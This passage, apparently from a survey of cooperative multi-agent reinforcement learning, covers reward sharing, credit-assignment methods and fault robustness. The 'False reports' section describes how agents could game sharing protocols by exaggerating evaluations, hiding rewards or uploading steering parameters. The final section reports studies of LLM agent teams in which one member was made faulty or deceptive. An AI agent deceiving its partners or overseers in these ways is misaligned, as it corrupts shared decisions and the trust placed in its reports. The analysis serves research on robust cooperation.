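Mao, Gong and Xiao (2020), in *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing*, compared global, local and mixed rewards for routers that divide traffic among several paths. The goal was to minimize the load on the network's busiest link, and the global reward was 1 minus that load. There were two local rewards. One applied the same formula to only the links attached to a router, and the other to only the links that the router's traffic could reach.

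A mixed reward added a local reward to the global one. In an adaptive version, the local part gradually faded during training, so that the agents ended up with an objective close to the real goal. The researchers ran each reward ten times on each of three networks. The table gives the share of runs that converged, with the average load on the busiest link in brackets (lower is better):

| Reward | Simple network | Moderate network | Complex network |
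|---|---|---|---|
| Global only | 30% (0.77) | 30% (0.73) | 10% (0.80) |
| Attached links only | 50% (0.80) | 40% (0.73) | 30% (0.75) |
| Reachable links only | 50% (0.74) | 50% (0.62) | 20% (0.70) |
| Global + attached | 60% (0.77) | 50% (0.64) | 50% (0.72) |
| Global + reachable | 80% (0.75) | 90% (0.68) | 30% (0.73) |
| Global + fading attached | 70% (0.70) | 70% (0.67) | 60% (0.73) |
| Global + fading reachable | 90% (0.73) | 90% (0.73) | 50% (0.65) |

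On every network, each mixture converged more often than either the global reward or the local reward it contained. The load results were less consistent. On the moderate network, the reachable-links reward alone gave the lowest load.

In the simple network, runs with the attached-links reward often went wrong on two links one step further away, which no learning router's reward included. A mixed reward covers those distant links while still giving each router a clear signal about its own.

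Mao and colleagues call their experiments preliminary, and the gap between 30% and 50% is only two runs out of ten. The fading rewards also worked only with careful settings, because the agents learned partly from stored experience whose rewards no longer matched the current objective. Still, fading is an attractive compromise because local rewards help at the start, when the agents know least, and have less chance to distort what they finally learn.

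### Keeping the group objective and removing the noise

None of these results shows that w = 1 is the wrong objective. The joint policy with the highest group reward is, by definition, the best one for fully cooperative agents. If they learn a worse policy, the learning has failed, and better credit assignment should fix it without making the agents more selfish.

Freed, Kapoor and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling*, tested a method based on this reasoning. Partial reward decoupling keeps the group reward as the objective. At every step, it estimates which agents' future rewards agent i's action can affect, and leaves the other rewards out of agent i's learning update. The researchers prove that this does not bias the update if the estimate is right, because the omitted terms average to zero.

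One example is a factory in which robot 1 supplies wheels, robot 2 supplies car bodies and robot 3 assembles them. Robots 1 and 2 can ignore each other's rewards as long as neither gets in the other's way, but both must consider robot 3's reward. If robot 1 breaks down and blocks robot 2, they must consider each other's rewards again. In effect, a robot gives weight w = 1 to the rewards of robots it can affect right now and w = 0 to the rewards of the rest.

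To estimate who affects whom, the method trains a network to predict each agent's future rewards. An attention mechanism in the network learns how much weight to give each agent's observations and actions. If the prediction of robot 2's rewards gives almost no weight to robot 1, the method drops robot 2's rewards from robot 1's update.

The researchers compared partial reward decoupling with selfish learning, full sharing and COMA, running each method five times. In one task, each of 30 agents had to reach a goal but was rewarded only for its partner's progress. Selfish agents made almost no progress because nothing they did affected their own reward. Partial reward decoupling learned faster than full sharing and reached a higher reward. COMA learned even faster but became unstable.

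An agent's action in this task affects one of the 30 rewards, and the other 29 are noise. By the noise formula, an agent with full sharing needs 30 times as many tries as one that learns only from its partner's reward. Lowering w to 0.5 raises this to 33 times, because it weakens the signal from the partner along with the noise. Decoupling removes only the noise, which no fixed w can do. Freed and colleagues measured the variance of the updates using the same networks for both methods, and late in training it was more than ten times lower with decoupling.

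They also tested a social dilemma in which two teams each had their own goal area. Agents earned more by running to the nearest area, but entering the other team's area penalized every member of that team. Selfish agents did very badly, and decoupling again reached a higher group reward than full sharing. In three collision-avoidance tasks, decoupling's advantage over full sharing was small when a collision affected all the other agents and larger when it affected only members of the same team. This is what one would expect if the benefit comes from ignoring irrelevant rewards.

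Kapoor and colleagues later combined decoupling with a multi-agent version of PPO and reported better results than QMIX, COMA and several other methods on tasks that include StarCraft II. They also developed a version for teams that receive only a single shared reward. In their experiments, scaling the other agents' contributions by the attention weights worked better than including or excluding them completely. Agents then learn with partial weights on one another, but the weights depend on who affects whom at that moment, and the goal is still to maximize the group reward.

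### Help that agents cannot see

Better credit assignment does not always work, even in a team of two. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2026) put two agents in a small grid world with two locked doors and one key. An agent gets a reward of 0.5 for opening its own door, and both get a further 1 if both doors are open. To earn the shared reward, the agent that opens its door first has to drop the key for the other. The dropped key is a "hidden gift" because each agent sees only the nine squares around it, so the one that finds the key can't tell whether its partner left it there.

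An agent loses nothing by dropping the key after using it and may earn the larger reward, so dropping the key is the best choice at any w from 0 to 1. Yet with all nine learning methods that the researchers tried, including COMA and QMIX, agents opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. Agents trained with COMA, QMIX and two related methods almost stopped dropping the key and often failed to open even one door. With some of the other methods, agents learned to open their own doors but not to help their partner.

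Telling the agents what action they had just taken helped, but only with a basic policy-gradient method. An agent that remembered its own actions could connect the later reward with having dropped the key. COMA, QMIX and a multi-agent version of PPO still failed with this information. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open did not help.

Even the successful agents' results varied widely from run to run. Malenfant and Richards say this is partly because the value of dropping the key depends on a partner that is still learning. They added a correction to the learning rule that made the results more consistent. They also report that agents were less successful without either the individual or the collective reward, so the individual reward helped them learn to earn the collective one.

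The study did not vary w, and it had only two agents, so the failures can't come from adding up many rewards. The results support the view that the objective was not at fault, since changing what the agents could remember was enough for one method to succeed. But the simplest method did best, which is a reason not to assume that an advanced credit-assignment method will make full sharing work.

### The missing comparison

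None of these experiments compares a well-tuned partial w with a well-tuned credit-assignment method. Radke and colleagues tried many weights in Cleanup, but only with agents that learned independently. Freed and colleagues compared decoupling only with w = 0 and w = 1. Durugkar and colleagues also used independent learners, and Mao and colleagues used only one learning method.

A fair test would train agents in the same environment with several values of w, both with and without decoupling, and spend equal effort tuning each combination. If the best w rose to 1 with decoupling, the benefit of partial sharing in Cleanup would have come from easier learning. If a smaller w still did better, the benefit would need another explanation, such as a personal stake leading agents to take on different roles.

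Until then, a designer who can train all the agents together has good reason to try credit assignment first, because it leaves the group's goal unchanged. Lowering w is simpler and needs no central critic, which matters when different companies build the agents. But if w falls below the threshold for cooperation, the agents will learn the wrong behaviour, and will learn it faster because there is less noise.

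## Methods that learn how much to cooperate

A designer who fixes w in advance has to search for a good value, and a value that works in one environment may fail in another. In several methods, agents make part of this choice during training by adjusting their rewards using feedback from others, setting their own sharing weights, or trading shares in each other's rewards. Some of these methods still need a preset weight, and almost all rely on agents to report truthfully.

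### Peer evaluation

In Hostallero and colleagues' method, agents tell each other whether a step turned out better or worse than they expected. Every agent has two networks. The mission network learns to predict the agent's own original rewards, and the action network chooses what to do. Training repeats four steps:

1. After an action, the mission network calculates an evaluation, z = r + γ × (value of the best next action) − (value it had predicted for the action taken).
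2. The agent sends z to its peers, which are usually the agents it can observe.
3. Each agent averages the evaluations it receives into a single number Z and changes its own reward to r + βZ.
4. The action network learns from the changed reward, and the mission network learns from the original one.

Agents reveal one number per step and keep their rewards, observations and policies private. After training they send no messages at all.

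Hostallero and colleagues tested the method on a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Independent learners ended up defecting. With peer evaluation, one agent's rewards changed as follows, and both agents learned to cooperate:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 → 3.11 | 0 → 0.10 |
| **Defect** | 4 → 1.11 | 1 → −1.90 |

Defecting now carries a penalty of about 2.9. A partner that has learned to expect 3 from mutual cooperation gets 0 when the agent defects, so it sends an evaluation close to −3. When the agent cooperates, the partner gets what it expected and sends an evaluation close to 0.

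The designer still chooses β. In a one-step game with two agents, β has the same effect as w, because the agent's action changes the partner's reward but not what the partner had predicted. Cooperation in this game therefore needs a β above one third. The agents learn the predictions, and subtracting them removes the part of a peer's reward that the peer already expected. This should reduce the noise that makes full sharing slow to learn.

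Evaluations also include expected future rewards, which mattered in a task with eight agents in a ring. Each agent had a target number of gems and could pass gems to its neighbours, but each transfer lowered the reward of both sender and receiver. Selfish agents that had reached their targets had no reason to let gems pass through, so they blocked others. QMIX agents with a joint reward came close to the targets but gave too little weight to the transfer penalties. Peer evaluation earned the highest total reward. When agents shared their immediate rewards instead of evaluations, performance got worse after the first quarter of training, because passing on a gem lowers reward immediately and the benefit comes only later.

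In a pursuit task, predators had to balance catching prey against saving energy. In one version, the best strategy was to focus on catching prey, but partial effort earned less than doing nothing. Agents with peer evaluation learned the best strategy, selfish agents saved their energy, and QMIX agents compromised between the two. The researchers ran each method only five or six times and have no proof that peer evaluation converges.

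### Separate selfish and social values

*Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* proposes a method called BAROCCO for using QMIX or COMA when agents also care about their own rewards. BAROCCO splits each agent's objective in two. If an agent mixes its own reward with the group reward, using a coefficient λ, its expected return is

(1 − λ) × (expected own return) + λ × (expected group return).

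An algorithm can therefore estimate the two returns separately and combine them afterwards. With QMIX, it works like this:

1. A selfish network for each agent learns to predict that agent's own return.
2. A social network for each agent learns to value the agent's actions for the group. QMIX's mixing network trains these networks together and so handles credit assignment.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest value of (1 − λ)Q_selfish + λQ_social.

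The selfish network has to predict the reward the agent will receive when acting on the combined value, so its training target is based on those actions rather than the most selfish ones. The COMA version combines two critics in the same way. During training, a central trainer needs every agent's rewards, observations and actions.

BAROCCO does not learn λ, which equals w when the group reward is a sum. This correspondence is only approximate with QMIX, because the mixing network can stretch or shrink an agent's individual values as long as they still rank its actions correctly. A λ of 0.5 may therefore not give the two parts the intended weights.

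In Harvest, an apple-picking game like Commons Harvest, five selfish agents collected about 200 apples per episode, while five agents trained with BAROCCO at λ = 1 collected more than 800. But independent learners given the summed reward, with no special credit assignment, did best. Lowering λ reduced the total and made the distribution fairer. In the Q-learning version, lowering λ to 0.9 reduced the total by only a few apples and made the distribution much more even.

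Results were different in Eldorado, a survival game in which two agents gather food and water and can rob each other. An agent gets a reward of 1 for surviving 1,000 steps and −1 for dying earlier. Selfish agents kept fighting and survived for about 800 steps on average. In the COMA version of BAROCCO, agents with λ = 1 let one of them collect all the resources, while agents with λ = 0.5 both survived. Since two survivors are also better for the group, the agents with λ = 1 had learned a suboptimal solution, and giving some weight to their own rewards helped agents avoid it. In the QMIX version, agents with λ = 1 did not have this problem.

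These results provide part of the comparison missing from the Cleanup experiments. With credit assignment, a smaller w can still help, but it raised the total in only one of the four combinations of algorithm and environment. The researchers repeated each experiment just three times.

Eldorado also shows how a shared reward can backfire when agents leave the game at different times. An agent that dies first no longer receives the penalty for the other's death. Ordinary COMA agents and agents with a summed reward therefore tried to die first. BAROCCO avoids this by adding up the agents' predicted returns instead of the rewards each receives while still in the game.

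Full concern for the group can also lead an agent to give up everything for a small gain in the group's total. In a modified prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 10, but the second player can instead choose "sacrifice", which gives the first player 21 and itself 0. In training, both agents defected up to λ = 0.3 and cooperated from 0.4 to 0.8. From 0.9, the second player sacrificed itself to raise the total from 20 to 21. The calculated threshold above which sacrifice beats cooperation is slightly higher, at about 0.91.

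### Agents that set their own weights

Radke and Tilbury (2023), in *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*, let each agent change its own credo, the weights it puts on its own reward, its team's and everyone's. An agent has two policies that learn at different speeds:

1. The behavioural policy acts in the environment and learns with PPO from the reward that the current credo produces.
2. After 96 episodes, the credo policy looks at the credo and at how much reward the behavioural policy earned with it.
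3. The credo policy then moves some weight from one part to another in steps of 0.2, or leaves the credo as it is. It learns with Q-learning and makes a random choice 20% of the time.

The agents put the shared parts of their rewards into pools, and each pool pays them in proportion to the weights they have chosen. If an agent shares only with the whole population and gives this a weight of ω_i, it receives

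(1 − ω_i) × r_i + ω_i × (average reward of all agents, weighted by their own ω).

Agents have to disclose their rewards and weights so that the pools can make these payments, but they don't have to reveal their policies.

Radke and Tilbury put six agents in Cleanup and started them all with full sharing. Agents that could change their credos reached a mean reward of 320, compared with 264 for agents that kept sharing everything. In one run, three agents cleaned the river and three picked apples at first. One cleaner later became a picker, and this split of two cleaners and four pickers was more efficient.

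In Tilbury and Radke's later experiments, learning the weights raised total earnings by 34.2% over fixed full sharing. Agents that shared only with their teammates still earned slightly more, though less equally. New agents trained with the learned weights fixed from the start earned the highest total, slightly more than the team-only agents, and distributed it much more equally. The learned weights were therefore useful, but changing them during training reduced earnings.

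### When keeping everything pays

The credo policy is trained to raise its own agent's reward after sharing, rather than the group's reward. Under the pool formula, an agent with an above-average reward is better off keeping it if no agent changes its behaviour.

Suppose two agents clean the river and earn nothing, while four pick 600 apples each. With full sharing, everyone receives 400. A picker that withdraws from the pool keeps its 600 and still benefits from the clean river, while the other five agents receive 360 each. If all the pickers withdraw, the cleaners receive nothing and have no reason to continue. A picker can learn that withdrawing will eventually leave it with fewer apples, but only if the effect of its own withdrawal is large and quick enough to notice.

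The weights in the run that Radke and Tilbury describe moved partly in this direction. In one team, the cleaner continued to share mostly with everyone, while the picker kept slightly more for itself. The agents did not stop sharing, perhaps because they started from full sharing and a fifth of their credo choices were random. Neither experiment started with selfish agents, so there is no evidence that such agents would learn to share.

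Peer evaluation has the same weakness if agents can choose β. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent with β = 1 cooperates even with a defector. Its partner can set β to 0, report its evaluations honestly, and earn 4 instead of 3. A conditional cooperator would respond by cooperating less, but Hostallero and colleagues' agents have a fixed β.

### Trading shares in each other's rewards

One remedy is to make an agent's share in others' rewards depend on an agreement that it cannot cancel alone. Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, tested several arrangements in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3.

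| Arrangement | What the agents learned | Total reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | Both defect | −4 |
| Compulsory equal sharing | Both cooperate | −2 |
| Sharing for one step if both choose it | Both defect | −4 |
| Lasting trades of 50% shares | Both cooperate | −2 |

The third and fourth arrangements both require two agents to agree, but they differ in how long the agreement lasts. When agents decide on sharing at every step, one can refuse to share and defect at the same time. Against a partner that cooperates and offers to share, this earns 0 instead of −1. A trade of shares stays in force until both agents agree to reverse it, so an agent that holds half of each reward can't take back the half of its own reward that it traded away just before defecting.

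With lasting trades, the agents first drifted into mutual defection and took a long time to develop cooperation. When they could trade in steps of 10%, each ended up with about 40% of its own reward and 60% of the other's, which corresponds to w = 1.5. In this game, any w above 0.5 would have been enough.

Kölle and colleagues also tested two agents in a small version of Cleanup. Before each episode, both agents proposed what percentage of their rewards to keep, and the higher proposal applied to both. If one proposed 40% and the other 80%, each kept 80% of its rewards and gave 20% to the other. Selfish agents earned very little. When agents could make proposals, the one that started near the river cleaned it and the other picked apples. Their joint reward rose to about 11, but the researchers could not tell whether it would stay there. Agents that had to share rewards equally also learned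 to divide the work.

Under this rule, an agent can still choose w = 0, but then its partner becomes selfish too, so the agent can't keep all of its own reward while receiving part of its partner's. This protection is weaker in larger groups, where an agent outside an agreement can eat the apples that the agreement makes possible. Kölle and colleagues leave larger groups and the pricing of shares to future work. Their agents could only swap equal percentages, even when one agent's rewards were worth far more than the other's.

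Agents have to disclose what they earn, and someone has to enforce the payments. In the experiments, the program did both.

### Voluntary federations

Agents can also cooperate by making their policies more alike. Dong, Li and colleagues, in *Beyond Mandatory Federations*, presented a method of this kind at the AAAI conference in 2025. A federation is a group whose members combine what they have learned. In the version with one central federation, training works as follows:

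1. The federation sends out two shared policies, one trained for the average reward and the other for equal rewards.
2. Each agent improves its own policy for its own reward, minus a penalty for moving too far from the shared policies.
3. Members upload their policies' parameters, and the federation averages them into the first shared policy.
4. The federation trains both shared policies further on the experience collected in the environment.

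If θ_i stands for the parameters of agent i's policy, the agent maximises

own return − (λ_u/2) × ‖θ_i − θ_average‖² − (λ_e/2) × ‖θ_i − θ_equal‖².

The designer fixes λ_u and λ_e, which control how strongly an agent has to resemble the shared policies. They don't correspond to a w because they don't measure how much the agent values others' rewards. In a second version without a central federation, agents exchange policy parameters or training updates directly in smaller groups. In both versions, members reveal a good deal about how they make decisions.

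Dong and colleagues ran the central version with half of the agents as members in three resource-sharing tasks. Members earned more than non-members in all three, which suggests that agents do worse by staying out. But the researchers chose the members and kept membership fixed, leaving free entry and exit to future work. The experiments therefore don't show whether agents would choose to join, or whether a member could do better by leaving once the shared policies are good.

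In the three tasks, the federation's total was no higher than that of selfish PPO learners, though both did better than agents trained on the average reward, so these tasks are a poor test of whether a federation can overcome selfishness. Compulsory membership produced the highest total, and the decentralised version nearly matched it when every agent took part. In Cleanup and Harvest, with groups of three and five, both voluntary versions earned more than independent learners given the average reward, as well as more than several methods with fairness rewards.

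### Incentives that follow the rewards

A preset incentive can also stop working when the environment's rewards change. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, give the example of an earlier method where agents send each other tokens of a fixed value x. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation requires x to be at least P − S and at least (T − R)/3. With Kölle and colleagues' payoffs, a token of 1 is enough. If all rewards become ten times as large, the token has to be worth 10, although the dilemma is the same.

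Their own method, DRIVE, calculates the incentive from the rewards:

1. An agent whose step went at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts this number from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference.
3. The sender adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward.
4. Each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has calculated from its own reward.

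Suppose agent 1 keeps defecting and earns 0 per step, while agent 2 keeps cooperating and earns −3. Agent 2 sends back −3 − 0 = −3. Agent 1's reward becomes −3 and agent 2's becomes 0, so the two have swapped rewards. Cooperating now earns more than defecting, both against a cooperator (−1 rather than −3) and against a defector (0 rather than −2). Multiplying all rewards by 10 or adding the same amount to each doesn't change this.

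The method penalizes a single defection much less. If both agents have cooperated for a long time, agent 2's average is still about −1, so it sends back −1. The defector ends up with −1, the same as if it had cooperated. The method removes the gain from occasional defection but hardly punishes it.

In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, DRIVE maintained cooperation after the payoffs changed. Agents that instead learned what incentives to give each other cooperated under the original payoffs but did worse after the change. Altmann and colleagues report the same advantage in longer-lasting dilemmas. They prove that DRIVE gives agents the right incentives in the prisoner's dilemma, but they do not claim that learning will always converge.

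### Choosing when to cooperate

Sometimes an agent only needs to know whether its partner has the same goal. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) studies an agent that sees a noisy signal of its partner's goals, which may overlap with its own. In one task, an agent earns 1 if both agents reach a corner that it values, or 0.2 if it goes to the centre, which it can do alone. It can't leave once it has arrived. Going to a corner has a higher expected reward than going to the centre if the probability that the partner will go there too is above 0.2.

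GRILL has two stages. It first learns from recordings of other agents how to pursue different goals, without labels for those goals. It then uses reinforcement learning to choose which goal to pursue with a given partner. A variant also learns to predict the partner's actions, which helps more when the goal signals are less informative.

Over 20 training runs, GRILL earned more reward than ordinary PPO and two methods that model the partner, both in this task and in one where agents collect fruit. It also adjusted better to how much the goals overlapped. Taylor-Davies and colleagues did not compare it with agents that share rewards, and all the experiments had just one partner.

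The GRILL agent is selfish (w = 0) and cooperates only when it expects to benefit. Choosing w = 0 is therefore not a problem, but the method does not solve social dilemmas, where an agent must give up some of its own reward to help the group.

### False reports

In the experiments, the training program passed on each agent's true rewards and evaluations. If different companies own the agents, they may have a reason to send something else:

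| Method | What agents reveal during training | How an agent could gain by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Peer evaluation | One evaluation per step | Exaggerate how much others' actions hurt or help it |
| BAROCCO | Rewards, observations and actions | Overstate its rewards for outcomes it prefers |
| Self-set weights and traded shares | Rewards, and the weights or shares | Hide part of its reward |
| Federations | Policy parameters or training updates | Upload values that steer others towards policies it benefits from |
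| DRIVE | Rewards after good steps, and differences from its average | Stay silent after a gain, or understate its average |
| GRILL | A noisy signal of its goals | Little to gain in the corner task |

Honesty matters less for GRILL because a partner gains nothing by attracting the agent to a corner the partner doesn't value. The other methods assume that agents report honestly, and their protocols don't check. Lasting trades prevent an agent from withdrawing its share, but not from hiding the reward it is supposed to share. DRIVE is especially easy to evade because a defector can avoid the penalty by not sending its reward.

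False evaluations can make a group worse off even if every agent is highly willing to cooperate. Suppose robot 1 can give up 3 to save robot 2 a loss of 1. With β = 1 and honest evaluations, robot 1 refuses. If robot 2 multiplies its evaluations by 4, robot 1 gives way and the group loses 2. When robots share rewards, a warehouse owner could make cheating harder by auditing the number of parcels each robot delivers. Evaluations are harder to audit because they depend on what a robot expected to happen. The owner could cap their size, but this would weaken honest warnings about serious harm.

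## What failing agents do to a cooperative team

A robot that exaggerates its reports can mislead its partners while still doing its own job. In other cases, an agent fails at the job itself. A fault is any departure of an agent from its trained policy. The harm to the team depends on what the agent does instead, how many agents are affected, and whether the others can detect the fault.

### Kinds of fault

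| What the agent does | Warehouse example | What its partners see |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | A robot's battery runs flat in an aisle | An obstacle that no longer moves |
| Acts at random | A damaged controller sends wrong commands | Erratic driving, which may look like a detour at first |
| Pursues another goal | A robot clears only its own company's parcels | Competent driving that doesn't help them |
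| Works against the team | A hacked robot blocks the busiest aisle | Perhaps nothing unusual until deliveries fall |

Some of these faults can harm the team much more than others. In the climbing game, when the row agent aims for the best outcome of 11, the team gets 0 if the column agent chooses column 3 because of its own preferences, −6.3 on average if it chooses at random, and −30 if it tries to harm the team.

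A larger team is more likely to have at least one agent fail. If each robot has an independent 10% chance of failing during a shift, at least one fails in 19% of shifts in a team of two and in 65% of shifts in a team of ten. But the total number of faulty agents may matter less than where they are. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits the number of faulty neighbours each reliable agent has, rather than the total in the team.

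Lee and colleagues also distinguish agents that follow the rules but make mistakes from agents that ignore the rules and may lie. Other agents can't tell the two apart, because both send wrong answers. The difference matters because an honest agent may correct itself after hearing from its partners. A fault can also go unnoticed, as in the two-button task, where an agent couldn't see that its partner had crashed.

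### Measuring robustness and resilience

Robustness is how well a group performs while a fault or disturbance lasts, and resilience is how well it recovers afterwards. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compute both as expected returns:

- Robustness is the team's average return while the disturbance acts.
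- Resilience is the team's average return from the state in which the disturbance left it, with no further disturbance.

Suppose two warehouse teams each normally deliver 100 parcels in ten minutes. In each team, one robot then drives around at random for ten minutes before a technician repairs it. Without discounting, the scores might be:

| | During the fault (robustness) | Ten minutes after the repair (resilience) |
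|---|---|---|
| Team A | 90 | 40 |
| Team B | 30 | 100 |

Team A's robots steer around the faulty one and keep delivering, but they haven't learned to clear the crates it has knocked over, which still block the aisles after the repair. Team B's robots stop whenever the faulty one comes near and return to normal as soon as it is fixed. Both teams deliver 130 parcels in the 20 minutes, so the total doesn't show the difference. If the repair took 30 minutes instead of 10, team A would deliver 310 parcels in the 40 minutes and team B 190.

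Li and colleagues describe similar cases with simulated quadrotors, which are drones with four rotors. In one task, false observations kept two drones from holding their positions, but they flew to their goals normally once the interference ended. They were resilient but not robust. In another task, the drones reached a shared goal despite extra obstacles, but did badly when they had to continue from a state close to the goal. One drone accelerated too hard and overshot, and then neither could settle. They were robust but not resilient, probably because they had rarely started so close to the goal in training. (The paper's appendix has the headings for these two cases the wrong way round.)

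A resilience score also depends on how much damage a team allowed during the disturbance. Each team starts its recovery from the state it reached under the disturbance, so a team that kept its aisles clear has less to repair and can score better even if it is no better at recovering.

### Testing 13 disturbances

Li and colleagues used these measures in an unusually large study of 82,620 experiments. They covered 18 tasks in four environments:

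- two robot hands that push, stack, throw and catch objects
- quadrotors that fly in formation or swap places without colliding
- traffic lights in a street grid, and lines of cars that adjust their speeds to one another
- solar inverters that keep the voltage in a power network within safe limits

All four tasks are simulations. The researchers call them "real-world" because they model physical robots or realistic traffic and power systems. The agents learned with one of three algorithms: MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO; HAPPO, a variant for agents with different roles; or MADDPG, which explores by adding noise to the agents' actions. In every task, all agents shared one reward.

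The researchers trained the teams without disturbances and then tested them with these:

| Target | Disturbances | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Random noise, the most misleading error at each step, or errors planned by a learning attacker, each applied to one agent or to all | 6 |
| Actions | Random actions, the worst-looking action at each step, or a harmful policy learned in advance, each applied to one agent or to all | 6 |
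| Environment | Changes to properties such as speeds, obstacle sizes or electricity demand, with the worst of 50 samples counted | 1 |

Only the six action disturbances are faults in the strict sense. An agent with a noisy sensor still follows its trained policy, even if its partners can't tell. None of the 13 disturbances makes an agent shut down or pursue a goal of its own.

The action faults were also mostly mild. A faulty agent followed the bad policy with probability ε and its trained policy otherwise, with ε = 0.1 when all agents were faulty and ε = 0.2 when only one was. In the climbing game, a column agent that does harm 20% of the time still leaves the team with an average of 0.8 × 11 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.8. If it acts at random 20% of the time, the average is about 7.5. (According to the appendix, a single agent with a learned harmful policy followed it all the time, which would be much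 more severe.)

The total of 82,620 experiments is the product of 34 configurations, 18 tasks, five random starting points and 27 tests. One test had no disturbance, 13 were for robustness and 13 were for resilience. An "experiment" is therefore one test of a trained team, so there were far fewer teams than experiments.

### Do good teams cope better?

Li and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the reward a team earns without any disturbance. Teams that did well on this measure also tended to be robust and resilient under mild disturbances. This link weakened almost linearly as disturbances became more severe, with a correlation between severity and weakening of 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience.

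The result for mild disturbances follows partly from measuring robustness as a team's total return under disturbance, rather than as the share of its normal return that it keeps. If a disturbance is too small to change anything, robustness equals normal performance. The result for severe disturbances is more informative. Suppose team A's normal return is 100 and team B's is 80. If a fault lowers each team's return by 5, team A still leads. If a worse fault stops a handover that only team A relies on, team A may fall to 20 and team B to 50.

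The evidence is weaker for action disturbances, which are closest to real faults. For robustness, the correlation between severity and how much the link weakened was only 0.37, which could easily be chance. It rose to 0.69 when the researchers excluded MADDPG, whose teams had coped unusually well with a single faulty agent, so the general trend may not hold for every algorithm.

A team that copes with one disturbance may also fail under another. Robustness to noisy observations correlated more strongly with robustness to other observation errors than with robustness to bad actions. Correlations were similarly weaker between disturbances that affected one agent and those that affected all of them. Li and colleagues call these kinds of robustness "uncorrelated", but their statistical tests show only that the correlations differed between the groups. A designer still has good reason to run separate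 tests for one badly faulty robot and for a fleet in which every robot makes occasional mistakes.

### Algorithms and training settings

None of the three algorithms was clearly best overall. MADDPG coped better with action disturbances, while MAPPO and HAPPO coped better with false observations. Li and colleagues point out that MADDPG adds noise to actions throughout training, so its agents have more practice with imperfect actions. This explanation is plausible and fits the crash experiments, in which agents coped better after training with partners that sometimes failed. The researchers attribute the advantage of MAPPO and HAPPO to their centralised critic, but this is less convincing because MADDPG uses centralised critics too.

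In nine of the 18 tasks, training settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Several changes helped on average:

- letting the critic learn faster than the policy
- using an activation function called Leaky ReLU, which keeps a small signal flowing through units that would otherwise switch off
- encouraging more exploration in MAPPO and HAPPO
- saving the version of a team with the best combined score for cooperation, robustness and resilience, instead of the last version

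The last change helped because robustness and resilience kept shifting after normal performance had levelled off. Sharing one network among all agents often lowered scores, although it worked well in the traffic tasks, where the agents had similar jobs. Two standard techniques for stabilising training also lowered scores on average.

With the best settings for each task, normal performance rose by 53%, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%. These gains are probably optimistic, since the researchers chose the settings using the same scores they reported. Choosing which version of a team to save has the same problem, because a team picked for its results under certain disturbances will look good under those disturbances. A fairer test would use disturbances that were not used in the selection.

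### Random behaviour during training

Sharing one network also caused trouble in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026). Weng and Lee put 900 agents on a grid, where each repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Each agent received a reward of 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector received 1 + D and the cooperator received −D, so a larger D made the dilemma harsher. A single network chose every agent's actions and learned from all the agents' experience.

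The agents explored by making some of their choices at random, and fewer as training went on. Weng and Lee varied the amount of this exploration, then switched learning off and tested all the agents at the same low level of randomness. Over 30 runs per setting, average cooperation fell as either exploration or D increased. The network's estimates of the values of cooperating and defecting also moved closer together, until they were almost equal.

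Cooperation held up much better when the network also received the current level of exploration and the stage of training. This suggests that cooperation had declined partly because agents couldn't tell whether their neighbours were exploring or had changed their policies. Splitting the agents into ten groups with separate networks made cooperation less sensitive to heavy exploration, but these agents cooperated much less to begin with.

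The study is only indirectly relevant to faults after training, because no agent failed during the tests and the extra randomness affected only what the agents had learned. It would be more relevant to a team that keeps learning in use, which Weng and Lee did not test. In such a team, a faulty robot's experience would enter the shared network and could change how the healthy robots behave.

Their agents were also selfish (w = 0). In this game, cooperating is better whatever a neighbour does if w exceeds D/(1 + D), which is only 0.2 when D = 0.25. The decline might therefore be smaller or absent in a team that shares rewards. Li and colleagues' teams shared a reward, and more exploration helped two of the three algorithms. The two results don't contradict each other, because the games and learning methods are so different, but they are a reason not to assume that exploration generally prepares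 agents for faults.

### Faulty members in teams of language models

Researchers study faulty members more directly in teams of large language models. The models receive roles and instructions in words and solve a task by exchanging messages. Researchers can make one model faulty and leave the rest unchanged.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, did this in six existing systems with two to five agents each. They either rewrote one agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes or inserted errors into its messages. The other agents did not know that anything was wrong. The loss depended on how the team was organised:

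| Structure | How the agents communicate | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Some agents discuss the task, and a higher-level agent directs or judges their work | 5.5% |
| Flat | All agents talk back and forth | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work on to the next | 23.7% |

Huang and colleagues explain that the higher-level agent sees several answers to the same problem, so it can reject a bad one. In a chain, an early mistake reaches every later agent.

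The ranking was the same for both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now well out of date. But only two systems represented each structure, and the systems also differed in their roles and instructions, so structure may not explain the whole difference. The size of the hierarchical teams' loss is also unclear, because the paper's conclusion gives it as 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault.

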